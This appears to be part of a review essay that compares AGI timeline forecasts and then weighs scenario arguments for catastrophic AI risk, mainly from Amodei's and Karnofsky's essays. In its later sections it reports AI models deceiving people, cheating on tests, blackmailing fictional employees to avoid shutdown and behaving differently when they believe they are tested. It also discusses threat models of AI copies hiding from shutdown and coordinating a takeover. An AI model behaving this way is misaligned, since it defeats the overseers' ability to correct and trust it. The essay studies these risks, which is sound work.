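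Sceptics of these surveys point out that forecasters have long placed AGI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether the recent shift to earlier dates reflects evidence or the same habit. The suspicion is fair, since respondents to the 2023 survey put "every task" 24 years away and LEAP's experts put AGI 24 years away in 2026. The 2022 survey doesn't fit the pattern, though, because its date was 38 years away.

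Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and revise them at any time, had an earlier median date for AGI, February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog on 4 September 2026. Metaculus has more than one question about AGI, with different criteria, and the commenter didn't say which one this was.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the question of when AI will be able to do something from the question of how it will affect the economy. They described three levels of AI in 2030 and asked economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for economic forecasts under each.

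In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

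Economists on average gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61 percent chance. Even so, the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, slightly above official forecasts. In the rapid scenario, economists expected that by 2050 the economy would grow by 3.5 percent a year and the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62 to 55 percent, with about half of that fall due to AI.

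An economy growing 3.5 percent a year doubles in twenty years, while one growing 30 percent a year, a rate that counts as explosive growth, becomes 190 times as large. Economists were therefore predicting growth at the high end of the normal range in a world where machines outdo people at most work. In growth models, that happens only if adoption is very slow or the remaining human tasks are a severe bottleneck. The economists gave both kinds of reason, and also cited past technologies that took decades to have an effect.

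Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how fast people thought AI would improve. Better tests of AI would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved. Neither the AI companies' employees nor the economists are well placed to settle it. The employees understand the technology, but their median forecast of 2.5 percent is the same as everyone else's, which suggests that many of them started from the usual growth rate and added a little. The economists know the history of growth, but it includes no machine like the one in the rapid scenario.

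Foreign policy experts agree even less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, described disagreement about almost everything in 2035 except that governments were failing to keep up.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming at a leading company and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They predicted that, over the following decade, superhuman AI would have a larger effect than the industrial revolution. 2027 was their most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later, as can happen when a forecast has a long tail of later possibilities. Many readers took 2027 as the date the forecasters expected.

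The group, now called the AI Futures Project, has revised its dates several times and uses three milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which lets a company do without its human researchers. The third is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as leading experts at almost all mental tasks. This is close to the expertise in Amodei's definition.

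At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives faster growth in METR's time horizons as a main reason. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he required for the automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, so his forecast depends on his judgement as well as on a detailed forecasting model.

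In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

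Lifland and colleagues support the new dates with several methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods start from the same METR estimate, so their agreement adds less support than independent methods would. That estimate is very uncertain and rests mostly on evidence that outsiders can't check. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they want companies to pause or slow down, and they warn that their modelling may contain errors. They deserve credit for publishing a number that was very unlikely according to their own model.

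Few scenarios of this kind are specific enough to grade, but Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded theirs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), they estimated that measurable progress had gone about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. By August, the estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was 70 to 90 percent. They had overestimated how much the public would care about AI by mid-2026, and the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as they had predicted.

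### Company leaders and sceptics

Amodei has given three dates for powerful AI:

- In October 2024, he wrote that it could come as early as 2026, but could also take much longer.
- In January 2026, Amodei wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further out.
- In June 2026, Amodei wrote that it was likely if AI kept improving with computing power, as it had for over a decade, for "only a year or two longer".

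His earliest date slipped by about eighteen months, from the start of 2026 to the middle of 2027, in the twenty months between his first and last statements. His wording also became more confident, moving from a possibility in 2024 to the likely result of a continuing trend in June 2026. The earlier statements are almost impossible to prove wrong because each allows for a much later date.

By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Nathan Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, ended the nine forecasts in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), notes that the forecast does not define AGI. Benaich graded his ten predictions from the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong. In November,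 Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts now thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

Company leaders have a reason to sound optimistic, because forecasts of early arrival attract investors, customers and staff. But they have also seen internal models that outsiders can't test. Their forecasts for the next year or so therefore deserve more weight than their forecasts for the next ten years, because knowing the current internal model is much less useful for predicting that far ahead.

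Among sceptics, François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports both, though its headline refers to an estimate that Kokotajlo has since abandoned.

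That survey was about how AGI might be reached, not when. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030 if they think someone will invent what current approaches lack. It's also unclear which of today's methods count as the "current approaches" of March 2025. Companies have since relied heavily on agents and on training with automatically checked answers, which some respondents would call scaling and others something new.

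### Which forecasts came early and which came late

Forecasts have been most clearly wrong in mathematics. One week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Metaculus forecasters expected someone to settle it around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected this in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still long after 2026.

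Traders on a real-money market then moved in the opposite direction. Within about a week, they raised the implied chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. (P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check.) Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5 percent was too low. A tenfold jump after one event suggests that traders had very little idea how AI's mathematical ability would develop.

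The table compares some dated forecasts with what happened. The four by public figures come from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger. Todd is the source for the first, third and fifth.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: AI solves a Millennium-type problem | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Metaculus: a proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis | About 2035 | November 2026 |
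| Todd: 97% on FrontierMath, a test of hard problems with known answers | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts: longest time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reaches $90 billion a year | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Missed; over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
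| Sam Altman of OpenAI: AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk: AI is smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a deep-learning pioneer: AI makes radiologists obsolete | 2021 | Missed |

Amodei's forecast about code came true later than he predicted, at least inside AI companies. Hinton's forecast about radiologists still hasn't come true five years after its deadline, and it is the strongest reason to be cautious about economic forecasts. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and a hospital needs someone to be accountable for the result.

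Todd reviewed the eighteen months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. He suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen. Stretching Amodei's June forecast by the same factor of one to three gives a range of mid-2027 to mid-2032. This range is only a rough guide because Todd derived the rule from much shorter forecasts.

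Some forecasts of AI's abilities were too cautious and Musk's was too bold, so no single correction would fix them all. The choice of forecasts also affects how accurate forecasters appear. AI Forecast Ledger collects the loudest predictions, which are more likely to fail. By September it had settled only five, one of which had come true (a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad). Todd chose a period in which AI progress sped up, which made forecasters who had adjusted to an earlier, slower period look foolish. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that nearly all the forecasters it tracks who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

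Sceptics have also been wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress AI has since made in mathematics, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and they have been right. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. That period runs until 2030, but American unemployment was still below 5 percent in May 2026.

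### The dates beside what AI can do now

Much of the apparent conflict between forecasts disappears when each date stands beside the event it refers to:

| Forecast | Event | Date | Main obstacle in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | Physical work |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Top-tenth performance in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century | Breadth and cost |
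| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | As good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Breadth and judgement |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI | Likely after one or two more years of scaling | Long autonomous work and breadth |

AI can already prove theorems that leading mathematicians tried and failed to prove, but it has not matched the best people in most other fields or worked reliably alone for days. If the trend in autonomy continues, with the time horizon at 80 percent success (now probably three to seven hours) doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 40 hours, a full working week, between August 2027 and January 2028. These dates fit the forecasts of Amodei and of Lifland and colleagues.

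The trend covers only tasks that a computer can check, and there is no comparable trend for running an office project or judging which experiment is worth doing. The LEAP experts' later date makes more sense for those abilities, particularly since their definition includes every office job. But the experts gave their answers in the spring, before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem and before METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their dates since then, and some of the panel would probably change theirs too.

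## Scenario arguments: from many expert copies to catastrophic risk

Knowing when powerful AI will arrive wouldn't be enough to judge how dangerous it would be. Nobody has observed such a system, so people who study the worst outcomes mostly argue from scenarios, assuming that the system exists and working out what could follow. These scenarios give good reason to think that millions of copies of an expert-level system could do enormous harm. They are a much weaker basis for judging how likely that harm is, because whether ability leads to power depends on things that the definition of powerful AI doesn't specify.

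### The national security adviser's problem

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine that they advise a major state on national security in about 2027. His argument runs as follows:

1. Fifty million people appear somewhere in the world, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist.
2. They think so fast that they can act ten times for every action anyone else takes.
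3. Nobody knows what they want. They could be completely obedient, or have motives that seem alien to us.
4. The adviser has to tell the head of state how serious this is.

Amodei concludes that a competent adviser would call it the most serious security threat in a century, "possibly ever".

That is easy to accept about people. Applying it to AI also requires accepting that copies of a model would resemble such a country in the ways that matter. The numbers are not far-fetched, although fifty million people at ten times normal speed would do as much thinking as 500 million at normal speed, and the largest site of late 2026 could do the thinking of perhaps 4 to 36 million.

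A bigger difference is that the thought experiment leaves out how the expert copies would arrive. Companies would already be running weaker versions of the system, on chips that somebody owns and can switch off, and the adviser would have AI systems too.

One reader on LessWrong also found it suspicious, in *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, that the threat is exactly the size of a country, large enough to be alarming but small enough to handle. Others replied that the numbers come from existing plans for computing clusters, and that any route to something much bigger would pass through this stage. The reply is convincing unless AI improves itself so quickly that the stage lasts only weeks.

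### Five risks and what each one needs

Amodei derives five risks from the thought experiment. He doesn't match them to the six properties in his definition, but some need far fewer of those properties than others:

| Risk | What could go wrong | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI | The systems pursue aims that conflict with people's | All six properties |
| Misuse for destruction | A terrorist uses an obedient system to kill on a large scale | Expertise in one dangerous field |
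| Seizure of power | A government or company uses obedient systems to dominate everyone else | All six, especially cooperation between copies and control of equipment |
| Economic disruption | Peaceful systems cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth | A remote worker's skills, autonomy, many copies and a low price |
| Indirect effects | Very rapid change destabilises society | Mostly whatever speeds up science |

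Someone using AI to cause mass destruction could be the first of these risks to appear, because a single copy of an expert AI might be enough. Amodei argues that very few people have both the skill and the wish to kill on a large scale, since those with the training usually have careers and a lot to lose. An expert AI would give the skill to people who want to kill but don't know how. He worries most about biology, where a disease spreads by itself while defenders have to organise.

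He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, and he admits that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project that takes months. But a very small share of users can still be dangerous. If one person in ten million had both the wish and the patience, a service with a billion users would have 100 of them.

Anthropic's main defence is to filter dangerous requests and answers, which adds close to 5 percent to the cost of running some of its models. A LessWrong reader points out that the essay never mentions open models, whose weights anyone can download. The omission is serious because a company can't monitor or withdraw a model once other people have the weights.

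Amodei is more worried about the seizure of power. Today's dictators need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that limit. He considers the Chinese government the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

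Economic disruption requires no bad intent at all. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, which employment data do not yet show. He also imagines AI companies supplying labour at 20 percent of its human cost and winning a quarter of a $60 trillion market:

$$0.20 \times 0.25 \times \$60\ \text{trillion} = \$3\ \text{trillion a year}$$

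He thinks democracy depends partly on the economy's reliance on ordinary people. If the economy could run without them, they would lose much of their influence over government, even if nobody tried to take it away.

The indirect effects are a catch-all for problems nobody has foreseen. His examples include attempts to raise human intelligence that also make people less stable, and people who let an AI direct every part of their lives. The second requires little more than an AI that is good at conversation, so it could happen well before powerful AI exists.

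### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Each of Amodei's geniuses is more capable than any living person, but Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. His Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes for the sake of argument that people build AI systems with roughly human skill at research and planning, and that for some reason these systems work together to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky then asks who would win.

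Karnofsky expected the first developer to run several hundred million copies, which would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces. In his scenario, the copies do well-paid work, use the money to buy more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Their number could reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one. Karnofsky thinks they could then build or take over enough weapons to defeat humanity.

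Earlier arguments, including Nick Bostrom's, relied on a superintelligence that invents overwhelming technology. Karnofsky's argument requires only that AIs be numerous, well resourced and coordinated, so the objection that intelligence may not rise far above the human level doesn't apply to it.

The growth in resources is the weakest part of the argument. The copies' owners, not the copies, would receive the income, and prices would fall as hundreds of millions of copies offered the same services. Karnofsky expects the systems to behave well for a long time while people put them to work throughout the economy, then act together when they have a real chance of winning. So if businesses and armies are slow to adopt AI, this scenario would also take longer to develop.

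### From ability to power

Amodei answers the common objection that software has no body by arguing that it could control existing robots, help build better ones, or pay people, who often work for someone they have never met. Karnofsky compares the systems to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack civilization using only the internet, and few people would feel safe from such an attack just because the attackers were far away.

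These replies show that AI doesn't need a body to have influence. But it would still depend on people to run power stations, mines and chip factories until robots could do that work. A system that wanted to keep running would have a strong reason not to destroy the workforce that maintained it. The lack of a body is a better argument against early human extinction than against AI domination, since AI could depend on workers and still control them.

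Power also depends on resources and permission. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were among the ablest people alive, but the American government decided how to use the bomb they built. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that danger depends on more than capability. For a system acting on its own, they also consider its autonomy, access to the outside world, ability to keep running and skill at strategy, as well as the weakness of the safeguards around it.

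The usual reply is that people will grant the access themselves because it is profitable. Anthropic, one of the companies responsible for controlling AI, already lets Claude write most of its code. Engineers can still inspect that code and revoke Claude's access, but this gets harder as the volume of code grows and the company comes to depend on Claude.

Karnofsky thinks a large enough population of copies could probably protect itself from being switched off by hiding its activities or winning human allies. He calls his account of how this might happen speculative, and it is less convincing than his arithmetic on the number of copies.

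Other AI systems might defend people against a dangerous one. Amodei gives three reasons not to rely on this:

- Companies train their systems in similar ways, so the same fault could appear in many of them.
- Training is so expensive that most systems may come from a handful of models.
- Some weapons are easier to use than to defend against, so a few bad systems could do great damage even if most are good.

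The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Models from different families share many errors, but fewer than models from the same family, so a defence that uses several families offers some protection. That defence would have to keep working, however. A participant in the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out that every later system would also have to be safe or be stopped by existing ones.

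Karnofsky instead argues that if the systems side with one another against people, it makes no difference how many companies own them. But this assumes that the copies share an aim, which an opponent would dispute.

Identical weights don't guarantee a shared aim, because a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and circumstances. In experiments, agents running on the same model but serving different people did badly at dividing a shared budget. Yet in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated in ways nobody had planned. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) counts agents conspiring with one another among the warning signs that sceptics once said they would wait for.

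Karnofsky's scenario, however, requires the copies to keep a shared plan secret for years, which is much harder than coordinating on a task without a plan. If each of a million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance per year of revealing the plan, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one would reveal it within a year. Copies with the same weights are not fully independent, so the real figure could be much lower.

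### Whether AI would try to take over

Amodei thinks a country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He therefore treats the likelihood of that choice as the main question, and he rejects both simple answers.

One objection is that AI does what its makers train it to do and has no source of dangerous impulses. He replies that developers have seen models deceive people, cheat on tests and, in experiments, blackmail fictional employees to avoid being shut down. In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, concluded that it was a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. The company fixed this by telling the model that cheating was allowed in those tasks, which suggests that it is hard to predict what a model will learn.

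Amodei disagrees with the opposite answer, that takeover is inevitable. The argument for it is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained on enough different tasks should learn to seek power everywhere, including from people. Amodei considers this argument vague and thinks people mistake it for proof. It assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. In his more moderate view, training produces many strange behaviours, some will be persistent and destructive, and in a powerful enough system one of them could cause a catastrophe. He believes that the risk is real and that humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

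Some LessWrong readers think Amodei has missed the point of the argument. They argue that gaining power is useful because of how the world works, whatever the psychology of today's models. Even if one developer builds a powerful system that doesn't seek power, another could build a stronger one that does. A defender of Amodei replied that a system can recognise an incentive without acting on it. For example, a programming agent might see that world domination would help it finish its code and still just write the code.

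The defender's argument is stronger for current models, and it is enough to show that power-seeking isn't inevitable in every capable system. The point about competition still holds, because it depends on what the most reckless developer does.

The experiments can't show how often a model would misbehave in real use. Critics call the blackmail tests artificial, and Amodei answers that real training may contain traps that are just as strange. One critic replied on LessWrong that Anthropic had designed the tests to predict behaviour in offices, so their realism matters a great deal. Good results are also hard to trust, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model's internals so that it believed it wasn't being tested, it behaved worse.

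### What a scenario can establish

Sienicki and Sienicki break one route to disaster into five steps: a hazardous process has real-world effects, these spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, a catastrophe hits all of civilization, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that AI can find security flaws, for instance, is evidence about the start of the route but only weak evidence about whether people could recover.

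The route has six transitions, counting the permanent outcome as the last. If each had a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain, once started, would have a 53 percent chance of reaching the end. At 50 percent each, the chance would be 1.6 percent. The 90 and 50 percent figures are invented, but they show how two careful people can read the same story and disagree widely about the danger.

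A scenario can show that an outcome follows from its premises and which premise the outcome depends on most. Karnofsky's essay does this well, showing that hostile, coordinated AI systems would be a grave threat even with only human-level abilities. It openly leaves the question of why they would be hostile for later, and it can't establish how likely they are to be hostile.

Extra detail often makes a scenario more persuasive, although each added detail makes that exact scenario less likely. It is also a mistake to dismiss the risk after refuting one scenario, because other routes may lead to the same result.

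A scenario argument also needs a specific outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a permanent loss of human control. Extinction is the hardest to argue for, since people are widely scattered and some could adapt to almost any disaster. Humans might permanently lose control without a disaster if they handed authority to AI through many small decisions and had no realistic way of taking it back.

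### Why harm could arrive before the benefits

Weak links slow down the benefits of AI because an economy needs nearly all of its essential tasks to improve. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones argues that the same weak links could speed up the damage, because disrupting a single one can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if it were bad at running a month-long project.

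A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose output is the harmonic average of ten equally important tasks, each starting at 1:

$$\text{output} = \frac{10}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_{10}}}$$

| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One task becomes infinitely productive | 1.11 |
| One task falls to a tenth of its level | 0.53 |

Perfecting one task adds 11 percent, while crippling one removes 47 percent. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opposing opinions about AI risk, lists a similar argument from the pessimists, that many things must go right for a complex system to work but one failure can break it.

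The calculation exaggerates lasting damage because it leaves out repairs, stockpiles and substitutes. For example, a bank that loses its computers for a day can restore them from backups. Attackers face weak links too, because a plan that needs knowledge, materials, money and secrecy fails if any of them is missing. AI that supplies only the knowledge may therefore not make the attack possible. Jones's asymmetry is strongest for attacks that can be carried out almost entirely with software, and weaker for those that require a laboratory or an army.

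In slides from May 2026, Jones also estimates how much it is worth paying to avoid a catastrophe. American economists often value a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what people pay to reduce small risks of death. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about 5 percent of GDP a year when spread over two decades. He thinks spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, would be easy to justify.

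Jones says this simple version ignores how well the spending would work. For 340 million Americans, eliminating a 1 percent risk would be worth about $1.7 trillion a year over the two decades. Spending $100 billion a year would pay for itself if it removed 6 percent of that risk. If the risk were 0.1 percent, the same spending would have to remove about 60 percent of it.
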